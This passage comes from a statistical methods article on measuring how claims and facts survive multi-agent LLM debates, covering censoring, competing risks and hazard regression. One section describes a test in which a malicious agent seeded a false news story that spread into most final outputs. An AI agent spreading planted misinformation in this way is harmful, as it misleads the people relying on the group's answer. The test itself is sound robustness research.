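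Stopping at consensus can also leave claims with little exposure, as in the main version of DREAM, Ban and colleagues' method. Of 116,622 cases, 104,438 ended after round 1. In that round each model had seen only the two starting positions, so any supporting claims it made were new, and in these cases there was no later round in which they could be lost. A survival analysis of round 1 claims would thus rest entirely on the remaining tenth of the debates, in which the models did not agree in round 1.

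Longer debates also ended with a correct answer less often in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks that included medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Most non-programming debates stopped at consensus or after five rounds. Of all debates, 24.3% ended after one round and 36.7% reached round 5 or beyond. The final answer was correct in 82.1% of the one-round debates and 46.4% of those that reached round 5 or beyond.

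In the standard protocol the models answered independently in round 1, so a debate that ended there involved no exchange. The models had given the same answer, which is more likely when a question is easy. The lower accuracy of longer debates therefore doesn't show that arguing made the answers worse, and these debates also produced 61% of all the correct answers. The link between debate length and accuracy still matters for survival analysis. If false claims are more common in debates that reach wrong answers, they will tend to be observed for longer than true ones and have more recorded opportunities to be lost.

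Running every debate for a fixed number of rounds avoids this problem but creates many rounds in which few answers change. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three models for twelve rounds on 600 questions, whether or not the models agreed. By the last round, few models were still changing their answers. Roughly 94% to 99% of the groups that began divided were unanimous by then, compared with about 36% in a control condition in which the models reconsidered the questions without seeing one another's answers.

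A claim that survives rounds 8 to 12 of such a debate may not have been challenged since round 3. Batra and colleagues recorded the last round in which any model changed its answer. A survival analysis of claims could use a similar marker to estimate the hazard separately before and after a group settles, so that rounds without challenges don't make claims look more resistant to attack than they are.

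### Competing events

A claim still unresolved when a debate stops could have been conceded if the debate had continued. But if only the first loss of a claim is counted, a claim that its author has dropped can no longer count as conceded. Concession, refutation and dropping are therefore competing events, and whichever happens first prevents the others.

The table follows 100 invented opening claims through debates that stop at different times. The example omits refutations to keep the arithmetic short. Claims marked "unresolved" survived the round, but their debates ended right after it.

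| Round | At risk | Conceded | Dropped | Unresolved | Survival function | Cumulative incidence of concession | Cumulative incidence of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 0.42 | 0.2275 | 0.3525 |

In round 1, debaters lose 25 of 100 claims, so the survival estimate is 0.75. They lose 21 of 70 in round 2, which lowers it to 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, and 6 of 30 in round 3, which lowers it to 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.42. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival function from censored data. It assumes that the censoring is independent.

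The cumulative incidence of concession is the probability that a debater concedes a claim by a given round, before any other kind of loss. For each kind of loss k, *Importance of competing risks in the analysis of anti-epileptic drug failure* first divides the number of losses of that kind by the number at risk, which gives a separate hazard hₖ. A claim can be lost in this way in round u only if it has survived everything up to then, so

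Iₖ(t) = Σ S(u − 1) × hₖ(u), summed over rounds u = 1 to t, with S(0) = 1

The hazard of concession is 0.1 in every round of the example, so its cumulative incidence is 1 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.525 × 0.1 = 0.2275. The hazards of dropping are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1, so its cumulative incidence is 1 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.525 × 0.1 = 0.3525. These two proportions and the 0.42 of claims that survive add up to 1.

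Simple counting gives different survival rates. At the end, 48 of the 100 claims (5 + 19 + 24) are still standing, but 24 of those 48 never faced all three rounds. Leaving those 24 out gives 24 survivors out of 76, or 32%, which is too low. Alligon and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of underestimate in simulated data with a true median lifetime of 25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25.09, while discarding censored cases gave 22.06.

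Another common mistake is to treat dropped claims as censored when studying concession. The estimate then becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, well above 0.2275. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* explains that this method treats subjects who have had a competing event as if they were still at risk. Here, that means allowing for concessions that can no longer happen. Treating conceded claims as censored when studying drops gives 0.388, which is also too high. Together with the 0.42 that survive, the two estimates add up to 1.079, although the three probabilities should sum to 1.

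The error can be large. Alligon and colleagues cite data on transplant patients in which the estimated five-year risk of relapse was 0.515 when deaths counted as censoring and 0.316 when they counted as competing events.

The figure of 0.271 estimates the share of claims that debaters would concede if they could never drop one. This estimate is right only if debaters would otherwise have conceded the dropped claims at the same rate as the rest. They may well drop the claims they would have had most trouble defending, in which case the true share would be higher.

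One minus the cumulative incidence of concession is also not a survival probability, because it includes claims that had a competing event first. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* makes the same point about patients. In the table, 77% of claims are not conceded, but only 42% survive.

The cumulative incidence of one kind of loss can also change when the hazard of another kind changes. Suppose a new prompt halves the hazard of dropping in every round and leaves the hazard of concession at 0.1. Survival rises to 0.561, but the cumulative incidence of concession also rises, from 0.2275 to 0.2485, because more claims remain for debaters to concede. Someone who saw only the rise in concessions might conclude that the prompt had made debaters more willing to admit mistakes. Reports should therefore give the hazard and the cumulative incidence for each kind of loss, as well as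 overall survival.

### Bounds and longer debates

Informative censoring is harder to correct. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) traces the difficulty to Tsiatis, who showed in 1975 that the data alone cannot in general determine the distribution of lifetimes when censoring may depend on the lifetime. The data still put bounds on that distribution, and *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) credits Peterson with deriving the tightest such bounds.

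In the table, 24 claims were unresolved before round 3. Survival would be 24% if all of them would have been lost by the end of round 3, and 48% if none would have been. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 42% lies between these bounds, while the raw share of claims left standing equals the upper bound. By the same reasoning, concession is between 20% and 44%, and dropping is between 32% and 56%.

Assumptions about missing outcomes can change a study's conclusion. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* compared the survival of cancer patients who did and didn't respond to pain treatment. Under the standard assumption, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Assuming that every patient lost to follow-up survived the full year also gave a non-significant difference (p = 0.21), but assuming that each died on the date of last contact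 gave a significant one (p = 0.026).

A comparison of true and false claims should combine the best case for one group with the worst case for the other. If both groups had the numbers in the table, the difference in survival could range from 24 percentage points in favour of true claims to 24 points in favour of false ones.

Weighting can sometimes narrow the range. An analyst estimates which measured features predict that observation will stop, then gives extra weight to cases that had those features but were still observed. *Investigation of the efficacy of the short regimen for rifampicin-resistant TB* applied this method to a tuberculosis trial in which patients with more serious side effects were more likely to be censored. But if a system always stops at consensus, no debate continues after the models agree, so there are no cases to give extra weight.

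The best remedy is therefore to continue a random sample of debates past consensus. Continuing all of them would take a lot of compute and might do little for accuracy. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) stopped debates between AI judges once the distribution of the judges' accuracy had barely changed for two rounds. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was within about one percentage point of the result after ten rounds. The test sets one stopping round for a whole batch of debates, which suits survival analysis better than a separate decision for each debate, as long as individual debates don't also stop at unanimity.

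Continuing a sample of debates after consensus makes it possible to measure the rate at which debaters lose standing claims, rather than assume it. If the sample showed a loss of 10% per round, applying that rate to the 24 claims in the table that were cut short would give an overall survival of 45%. At 40% per round, overall survival would be 37%.

Researchers must also decide how to continue the debate. Models that agree may only repeat themselves, so a low hazard could mean that no model was challenging the claims. A new challenger would test the claims harder, but this would measure their survival under renewed attack, which may differ from their survival had the original debate gone on. If the sample is large enough to split, researchers could continue some debates with the original models and others with a new challenger.

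## Survival curves from published fact-retention counts

Wan and colleagues published fact-retention counts in June 2026 using a framework called DelibTrace. Its design avoids most of these censoring problems because every fact is at risk from round 1 and every discussion runs for three rounds. The counts can be converted into approximate hazards, although they are not lifetimes. They cover only facts that the researchers supplied and do not separate drops from other kinds of loss.

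### How DelibTrace works

The 710 ethics cases come from posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, where human readers disagreed about the answer. The 1,044 news cases are articles that GPT-5 judged likely to cause controversy. GPT-5 reduced each case's background to a list of facts, with an average of 11.8 for ethics and 15.8 for news. It then marked facts as critical if they could influence the answer to a yes-or-no question about the case, with an average of 7.6 for ethics and 8.2 for news.

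Next, GPT-5 grouped the facts into four overlapping perspectives, each like the view of someone who knew only part of the story. Each agent received one perspective and a starting answer, and wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts. In each later round, it read other agents' posts and updated its view in one paragraph. It was prompted to keep its known facts as far as possible.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. Each agent read every other agent's posts in fully connected discussions, only its neighbours' posts in a chain, and only the posts of the agents directly above and below it in a binary tree. After every round, GPT-5 compared each post with the full list of facts and recorded which facts the post expressed.

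Three human annotators checked parts of this process. When they chose the critical fact from a pair, they matched GPT-5's label 76.7% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and their agreement with one another was only 0.541. They correctly recognised the assigned facts in agents' posts 90.0% of the time and the assigned stance 98.0% of the time. The checks did not measure GPT-5's error rate when matching facts in each round, and any fact it missed would be counted as lost.

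### Approximate hazards

If R(t) is the retention after round t, an approximate hazard is the share of the previous round's retention that has disappeared:

h(t) ≈ 1 − R(t)/R(t − 1)

The table applies this formula to critical facts in fully connected discussions. A fact counts as retained if any agent still mentions it. The hazards are illustrative conversions that Wan and colleagues did not publish.

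| Model | Cases | Retention before the discussion and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Approximate hazard in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ethics | 1.00, 0.790, 0.601, 0.465 | 21%, 24%, 23% |
| Gemini 3 | Ethics | 1.00, 0.929, 0.847, 0.767 | 7%, 9%, 9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Ethics | 1.00, 0.952, 0.852, 0.783 | 5%, 11%, 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | News | 1.00, 0.659, 0.435, 0.322 | 34%, 34%, 26% |
| Gemini 3 | News | 0.999, 0.849, 0.727, 0.648 | 15%, 14%, 11% |
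| Qwen 3.5 | News | 0.998, 0.924, 0.800, 0.715 | 7%, 13%, 11% |

On ethics cases, the hazard for GPT-4.1 stayed between 21% and 24%, so there is no sign that facts surviving the first round were less likely to be lost in the next two.

The choice of model made a large difference. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 writes less. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to briefly describe 100 newspaper articles, GPT-4.1 used 86.6 words on average, Qwen 3.5 used 133.3 and Gemini 3 used 145.7. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 wrote the most but retained slightly less than Qwen 3.5.

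Communication structure mattered mainly for GPT-4.1. When its agents communicated in a chain, the hazards on ethics cases were about 19%, 35% and 32%, and only 36.0% of critical facts remained at the end. Full connection slowed the later losses, perhaps because agents who read every post have more chances to pick up a fact before its original holder drops it. For the other two models, final retention on ethics cases differed by only about one percentage point between structures.

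All three models lost critical facts faster on news than on ethics. The news backgrounds contained more facts, and fewer agents may have known each one. The published averages imply that a critical fact appeared in about 2.3 of the four perspectives in ethics and 1.9 in news. Human groups are more likely to mention and repeat information that several members hold, according to research reviewed in *Consilience* (2026).

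The same difference complicates the comparison between critical and non-critical facts. In the GPT-4.1 ethics discussions, a rough subtraction suggests that only about 8% of non-critical facts were still present after round 3, compared with 46.5% of critical ones. But a non-critical fact belonged to only about 1.5 perspectives, so having fewer holders may explain part of the gap.

### Why agent-level curves fall faster

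In the same fully connected GPT-4.1 ethics discussions, the agent-level score, which tracks each agent's own critical facts, averaged 0.964 before the discussion, then fell to 0.350, 0.247 and 0.183. The same conversion gives hazards of 64%, 29% and 26%. The system-level hazard was nearly constant, so the shape of the survival curve depends on whether retention is measured for each agent or for the whole system.

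Part of the difference comes from shared facts. Suppose two agents hold a fact, each has a 30% chance of dropping it in every round, and neither recovers it. The system loses the fact only when both have dropped it. The chance that at least one still mentions it is 91% after one round, 74% after two and 57% after three. The system's hazard is therefore 9%, 19% and 23% in those rounds, which is lower than each agent's constant 30% but rising.

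Agents also lower their own scores when they pick up facts from others, because the score is a Jaccard index. It compares the facts an agent was given with the facts in its latest post, dividing the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either.

In one published example of the effect, a woman asks whether she would be wrong to let her boyfriend miss their holiday because he has not renewed his passport. One agent began with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. After round 1, its post contained facts 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so it had kept four of its six facts (67%) and gained fact 8. The two sets share four of seven distinct facts, a Jaccard index of 57%.

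In an average ethics case, an agent received 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts. If it kept them all and learned all the others, its Jaccard index would fall to about 0.57, which converts to a hazard of 43% even though the agent lost no facts. Some of the steep fall in round 1 may therefore reflect learning. Some may also come from the change of prompt, since only the opening prompt required agents to mention every fact.

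### Loss from restating and loss from discussion

A model can lose facts just by rewriting its own post. To measure this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On news cases, these agents lost 19.2% of critical facts, compared with 67.8% in fully connected discussions. Assuming a constant hazard, that is about 7% per round without discussion and 31% with it. If rewriting removes facts at the same rate in both settings, discussion adds a hazard of about 26% per round, because the per-round survival rates multiply (0.93 × 0.74 ≈ 0.69).

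That assumption may be wrong, because an agent in a discussion has to answer other posts within the same single paragraph, which leaves less room for its own facts. The no-interaction condition removes both the other agents' arguments and the extra material to answer. Comparing the two conditions therefore shows that discussion increases the loss of facts, but not whether agents drop facts because others persuade them or because they run out of space. A control group that read equally long posts without opposing arguments would help separate these explanations.

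Restating a message need not lose many facts. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed messages containing twelve facts along a chain of models. Each model saw only the previous message and had to restate it in full. After six steps, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format tested, while a small 1.5-billion-parameter model had kept 61% to 82%.

Instructions also affect these baselines. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which a chain of agents, told to be as accurate as possible, passed on a message with very little distortion. After repeating the experiment without that instruction, the researchers attributed the high fidelity to the prompt. DelibTrace also asked agents to keep their facts, so agents without that instruction might lose more than 19.2% through restating.

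### Which facts last

GPT-5 rated the facts on a scale from 1, for fine detail, to 5, for highly abstract statements. Retained facts averaged 2.73 and lost facts 2.33. In the passport case, an agent wrote in its opening post that the passport expired in May 2018, but in its next post it mentioned only how long the passport had been out of date.

The matching rule may have caused part of this difference. GPT-5 had to reject any fact that a post only partly supported, so a detailed fact counts as lost if an agent rewrites it in vaguer terms, while an abstract fact can survive such rewriting.

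GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the discussion would significantly mislead a reader in 31.0% of ethics cases after round 1 and 64.5% after round 3. Lower retention was associated with a more misleading picture of the case, but the correlations were modest (−0.26 for ethics and −0.31 for news), and losing one important qualification can matter more than losing several minor facts.

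### Mixed models and a malicious agent

Wan and colleagues tested whether mixing models would preserve more facts. On news cases, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for groups of three GPT versions. They concluded that model diversity can slow the loss of facts.

The mixed groups may have retained more facts than the GPT groups because two of their three models lose facts more slowly, without any benefit from diversity itself. Gemini 3 groups retained 62% to 65% of critical news facts, depending on the communication structure, and Qwen 3.5 groups retained 70% to 72%. Both did better than the mixed groups. Changing the agents' personalities made little difference to retention. Agents told to be stubborn kept a wider range of opinions but not many more facts.

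In another test on news cases, one agent received a false story based on the article and argued for the opposite answer to the rest of the group. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the system's final outputs and in the conclusions of 37.4% of the other agents. When it had appeared early, it was gone by the end in only 12.6% of cases.

With a malicious agent, retention of true critical facts in the news data fell to 19.3%. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% without the agent, but 46.5% matches their ethics result. Their main result for news was 32.2%, which would make the drop about 13 percentage points instead of 27.

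GPT-5's scoring may partly explain why the false story appeared to survive better than the facts. It counted a partial statement or an implication as a sign of the misinformation, but accepted a true fact only if the post fully supported it. The malicious agent also had a reason to keep repeating its story. Nobody argued for the error in Zeng's chains, but when he replaced one name with a wrong one, the small model still carried it through three more steps in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

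### Why retention is not survival

A survival function can only fall, because a claim's first loss ends its lifetime. Retention can rise again when facts return. If a share h of the facts present is lost in a round and a share r of the absent facts comes back, then

R(t) = R(t − 1)(1 − h) + (1 − R(t − 1))r

Suppose 60% of facts are present, the hazard h is 30% and the recovery rate r is 10%. Retention falls to 46%, and the conversion gives a hazard of 23% instead of the true 30%. In DelibTrace this underestimate is probably worse for single agents than for the whole system. An agent can regain a fact by reading another agent's post, but the later prompts don't repeat the original facts, so a fact that has vanished from every post is hard to recover.

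*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which retention rose during a discussion. Five GPT-4o-mini agents discussed 40 short news cases under several sets of rules, and the researchers scored how much of the original news each agent's posts preserved. Under one set of rules, agents first wrote alone and then shared their ideas, with extra instructions about sharing new ones. The average score fell from 0.756 to 0.366 in the second stage, then rose to 0.451 in the third. The conversion would give a hazard of −23% for the third stage, but a probability cannot be negative.

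The same study traced claims that the agents added themselves, linking each claim and its later restatements into a lineage. In free discussion, between 61% and 79% of the content of these claims carried over from one public stage to the next, but only 21% of lineages lasted two or more stages. The 21% figure is based on all lineages, including those that began in the last stage and so could last only one. If equal numbers began in each of five stages and none were lost, only 80% would last at least two stages and 20% all five. Jiang and colleagues also compared one final summary of four separate discussions with each discussion in turn, so points from the other three would often look like new lineages that lasted a single stage.

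A published retention figure is also an average that gives each case equal weight, however many facts the case contains. If one case keeps 3 of 15 facts and another keeps 4 of 5, their average retention is 50%, but only 7 of the 20 facts, or 35%, survive. A hazard calculated from such averages may therefore differ from the proportion of facts lost.

Facts in the same case also tend to survive or disappear together. For GPT-4.1 on critical ethics facts, the standard deviation of final retention between cases was 0.259. If the 7.6 facts per case had survived independently, each with a probability of 0.465, the standard deviation would have been about 0.18. Treating every fact as an independent observation would therefore overstate the precision of a survival estimate. Some of the extra variation may come from unmeasured differences between cases.

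A record for every fact, agent and round would solve several of these problems. An analyst could count first losses separately from returns, pool facts across cases, and distinguish a fact that an agent dropped from one that it learned. The analyst could also compare facts of similar importance and detail to see whether those that more agents held at the start last longer.

In Zeng's study, 94% of the facts that the small model had transmitted correctly at the first step were still correct at the sixth when messages used a fixed set of labelled fields. In the other formats, the share was between 74% and 85%. Because this measure excludes facts lost at the first step, it separates later losses from initial ones. DelibTrace's matching program returned the identification numbers of the facts it found in each post, which is the information needed to calculate the same measure for discussions.

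## Fitting a hazard model to claims

Once coders have recorded what happened to each claim in each round, an analyst can fit a regression model to estimate how the hazard depends on a claim's truth, its author and the attacks on it. The model estimates the effect of each feature from all the claims together, whereas splitting the claims by all of these features at once would leave only a handful in each group.

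The methods come from statistics and medicine, and the examples with claims are illustrations. The two applications to language models described below fitted hazard models to whole episodes or conversations, not to individual claims.

### One row per claim per round

The data table has one row per claim for each round in which that claim was at risk. The six rows below come from the invented bus debate, which lasted four rounds. Suppose an independent check found that the claims about the grant and the depot are false and the other two are true.

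| Alice's claim | Debate round | Age | False (x) | Attacks in earlier rounds | Lost | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state grant covers the full price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Conceded |
| Passengers prefer quiet buses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Dropped |
| The depot can charge forty buses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The depot can charge forty buses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuted |
| Electric buses cost less on flat routes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
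| Electric buses cost less on flat routes | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The depot claim has two rows because it survived round 1 and the judge refuted it in round 2. Alice first made the claim about flat routes in round 2, so its rows begin in round 3. That claim survived to the end, so both its rows have a 0 under "Lost". Censoring needs no special code because the rows just stop. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* handles late entry the same way, by omitting rows from before observation began.

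A covariate can change from one row to the next, as the number of attacks on the depot claim does. Each row should use the value at the start of the round, because a later count might include the attack that led to the loss. The table can also include both age and debate round, but the debate round always equals the starting round plus the age, so no model can separate straight-line trends in all three.

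Each row contributes one factor to the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model. The factor is h if the claim was lost in that round and 1 − h if it was not. The two depot rows give (1 − h(1)) × h(2), which is the probability that T = 2. Suresh and colleagues point out that this product has the same form as the likelihood for independent yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression software can therefore fit the model, even though several rows describe the same claim. This does not address dependence between different claims.

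### Two forms of the model

The most common discrete-time model uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

Here x is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. The parameter αₜ sets the hazard of true claims in round t, and β shifts it for false claims. Each round has its own α, so the hazard can rise and fall in any pattern. This takes only five parameters in a five-round debate.

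The alternative is the complementary log-log form:

log[−log(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

Suresh and colleagues omit the "1 −" from the left-hand side, a misprint that would reverse the direction of every effect. With the "1 −" included, e^β is the hazard ratio of the matching continuous-time model. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. The chance that a false claim gets through a round equals the chance that a true claim does, raised to the power e^β.

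Suppose that in every round false claims have a hazard of 0.30 and true claims a hazard of 0.20. There are three ways to express the difference:

- The risk ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.
- The odds ratio is (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.71, so the logit model gives β = 0.54.
- The hazard ratio is log(0.70) / log(0.80) = 1.60, so the complementary log-log model gives β = 0.47.

The risk ratio of 1.50, the odds ratio of 1.71 and the hazard ratio of 1.60 all describe the same data, in which each round removes 20% of the remaining true claims and 30% of the remaining false ones. After three rounds, 0.8³ or 51.2% of true claims survive, compared with 0.7³ or 34.3% of false ones. Raising 0.512 to the power of the hazard ratio, 1.60, also gives 0.343. Reading the odds ratio as "71% more likely to be lost" overstates the difference, because a false claim is only 50% more likely than a true one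 to be lost in each round.

The choice of model matters more when the hazard varies between rounds, because each model holds a different ratio constant. The table shows what each model would predict for false claims if the hazard of true claims changed.

| Hazard of true claims | Hazard of false claims, odds ratio 1.71 | Hazard of false claims, hazard ratio 1.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
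| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 0.632 | 0.670 |

The two forms give nearly the same ratio when hazards are low. The approximate hazards for GPT-4.1 in DelibTrace were between 21% and 34%, high enough for the ratios to differ, so readers need to know which one is reported.

*Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* recommends the complementary log-log form when an event can occur at any moment within an interval. A debater can concede only when it speaks, usually once per round, which favours the logit form. However, some researchers choose the complementary log-log form because its coefficients are easier to interpret, as in *Lower testosterone levels are associated with higher risk of death in men*.

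Both forms assume that β is the same in every round. As Suresh and colleagues note, this prevents the hazards of two groups from crossing. But a fluent false claim might outlast true ones for two rounds and then fail when an opponent finds the flaw. Letting β differ between rounds would allow for this, but would make the estimates less precise. Chen (2024) warns in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that the related assumption of proportional hazards often does not hold in practice.

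### Why a Cox model fits debates poorly

The Cox model is the standard regression model in medical survival analysis. It assumes that the hazard at any moment is a baseline hazard multiplied by e^βx, so the hazard ratio stays constant over time. It estimates β from the order in which events occur, without specifying the baseline.

Many claims in a debate are lost in the same round, so their losses have no order. Software can approximate one, but with this many ties the estimate depends on the method. Suppose 100 true and 100 false claims enter a round, and 20 true and 30 false ones are lost. Breslow's approximation keeps every tied claim in the comparison group for each loss and gives a ratio of 1.5. Efron's approximation gradually reduces the weight of the tied claims and gives about 1.59. The exact method for discrete data gives about 1.71. These values are close to the risk ratio, hazard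 ratio and odds ratio, respectively, from the previous example, but software may label all three a hazard ratio.

Ties also distort estimates of the baseline hazard. Meir and Gorfine (2023), in *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, simulated 2,000 subjects with nine possible event times and two kinds of event. A standard Cox analysis gave substantially biased baseline hazards with all three methods of handling ties, while their discrete-time method was almost unbiased. The same happened with 5,000 subjects and 50 event times. A debate with three to five rounds has even fewer possible event times, and a biased baseline would distort the survival curves calculated from it.

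### Accelerated failure time models

An accelerated failure time model describes how a covariate stretches or shrinks lifetimes:

log T = μ + βx + σε

The term ε is random variation, and σ sets its size. Being false multiplies a claim's lifetime by e^β, the acceleration factor. With a factor of 0.5, false claims would last half as long as comparable true ones. A negative β therefore means earlier loss, the opposite of its meaning in a hazard model.

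The analyst has to choose a distribution for the lifetimes, commonly the Weibull, whose survival function is S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ]. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and is constant if k equals 1. If k = 1 and the other numbers match the earlier example, the median lifetime is 3.1 rounds for true claims and 1.9 for false ones, an acceleration factor of 0.63.

An accelerated failure time model gives results such as "false claims last 63% as long", which are easier to understand than a ratio of hazards. But the model treats time as continuous, so it needs adjusting when the data show only the round in which a claim was lost. If most claims are still standing when a debate ends after round 3, an estimate of median survival beyond that round also depends entirely on the assumed distribution. Discrete-time models need fewer assumptions for short debates.

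### Claims from the same debate

Claims in one debate share a question, a judge and debaters, so their lifetimes tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With m claims per debate, the variance of an estimate such as the overall hazard is larger than it would be for independent claims by a factor called the design effect:

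design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 claims per debate and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. A sample of 4,000 claims from 100 debates would then carry about as much information as 816 independent claims (4,000 / 4.9). The formula is approximate, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats this kind of effective sample size as a first-order heuristic.

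Suppose researchers use a new prompt in half of the 100 debates, and the first-round hazard is 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it. If they treated the 4,000 claims as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would be 1.48–1.98. Allowing for the design effect widens it to 1.24–2.37.

Claims from different debates can also be correlated if the debates address the same question. If the 100 debates covered only ten questions, and claims about the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 claims would carry about as much information as 98 independent ones. Debating new questions would then add much more information than running more debates on the old ones.

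The correction works differently for comparisons within a debate than for comparisons between debates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, includes both kinds of comparison, with prompts in place of debates. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so for comparisons between prompts, 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. But every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts cancelled out in comparisons between models. The usual design effect would have increased the standard errors for those comparisons when they should have been reduced.

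True and false claims often appear in the same debate, so comparing them can benefit in the same way. Suppose half of the claims in each debate are false, and a difficult debate raises the hazard of both kinds equally. With a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 claims would then give as much precision as about 4,444 independent ones, so the figure of 816 would be far too low.

This advantage depends on separating a claim's truth from its authorship. In an adversarial debate, the side defending the wrong answer probably makes most of the false claims. If that side is also the weaker model, its claims may fail sooner whether or not they are true. The analyst needs enough true claims from the side with the wrong answer, and enough false ones from the other side, to distinguish the effect of truth from the effect of who made the claim. Having each model defend both answers in different debates would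 help.

The analyst should also estimate the correlation separately for true and false claims. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling two groups with different average outcomes can make that difference look like correlation within clusters.

### Clustered errors and random effects

Clustered standard errors leave the estimate of β unchanged but calculate its uncertainty from the variation between debates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the method as a sliding scale. If all the claims in a debate behaved identically, each debate would count as one observation, and if the claims were unrelated, the result would match the ordinary standard error.

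The method needs many debates because clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

A random-effects model instead includes the differences between debates in the hazard:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx + u + v

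Here u is a value shared by all the claims in a debate, and v is one shared by all the claims from one author. The model assumes that these values vary around zero and estimates their spread. In survival analysis, these random effects are also called frailties. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* applies a model of this type to patients grouped by area, with one row per patient per year.

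Frailties affect the shape of the hazard as well as its uncertainty. *A tutorial on frailty models* explains that survivors increasingly have low frailty. Suppose half of the claims come from debates with a constant hazard of 0.1 and half from debates with a constant hazard of 0.5. The overall hazard falls from 0.30 in round 1 to 0.24 in round 2 and 0.19 in round 3, although no claim has become harder to overturn. A random effect for each debate can account for this decline.

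The two methods can also give different odds ratios that are both correct. Suppose that within every debate, the odds of loss are twice as high for false claims as for true ones, and that true claims have a hazard of 0.1 in half of the debates and 0.5 in the other half. Averaged over debates, the first-round hazards are 0.30 for true claims and 0.42 for false ones, an odds ratio of 1.72. A random-effects model would estimate the within-debate ratio of 2, while an ordinary logit model with clustered errors would estimate the average ratio of 1.72. *Who Gets Named* fits a random-effects model and checks its standard errors against a clustered method.

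Neither method fully captures how claims depend on one another's content. If Bob shows that the flight to Bali leaves in a month, he also undermines Alice's claim that her passport will not arrive in time. An analyst could record which premises each claim rests on and add a covariate that changes from 0 to 1 when a claim loses a premise. Opposing claims create the reverse problem, because refuting Alice's claim may help Bob's survive. A shared frailty cannot represent this effect, because it makes the lifetimes of claims in the same debate more alike.

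### Separate models for each kind of loss

Concessions, refutations and drops are competing events, and a single model of loss can hide differences between them. The analyst therefore fits a separate model for each, with its own αs and β. For the concession model, the analyst codes each row as 1 if the claim was conceded in that round and 0 otherwise. The other two models use the same coding for refutations and drops.

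In continuous time, the likelihood splits exactly into one part for each kind of event. Meir and Gorfine explain that it does not in discrete time, because each claim can be lost in only one of several ways within a round. Separate yes-or-no regressions still approach the correct values as the sample grows, although they may be less precise than a joint model. Meir and Gorfine applied their own version to 25,170 intensive care stays, which had only 28 distinct lengths. Of the stays, 69.0% ended with discharge home, 21.4% with a transfer and 6.1% with death.

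A common alternative, the multinomial logit, models all the kinds of loss together and compares each with survival, so its coefficients have a different meaning. In the next table, the total hazards are again 0.20 for true claims and 0.30 for false ones.

| Kind of loss | Hazard, true claims | Hazard, false claims | Odds ratio, separate models | Odds ratio, multinomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
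| Conceded | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Refuted | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| Dropped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

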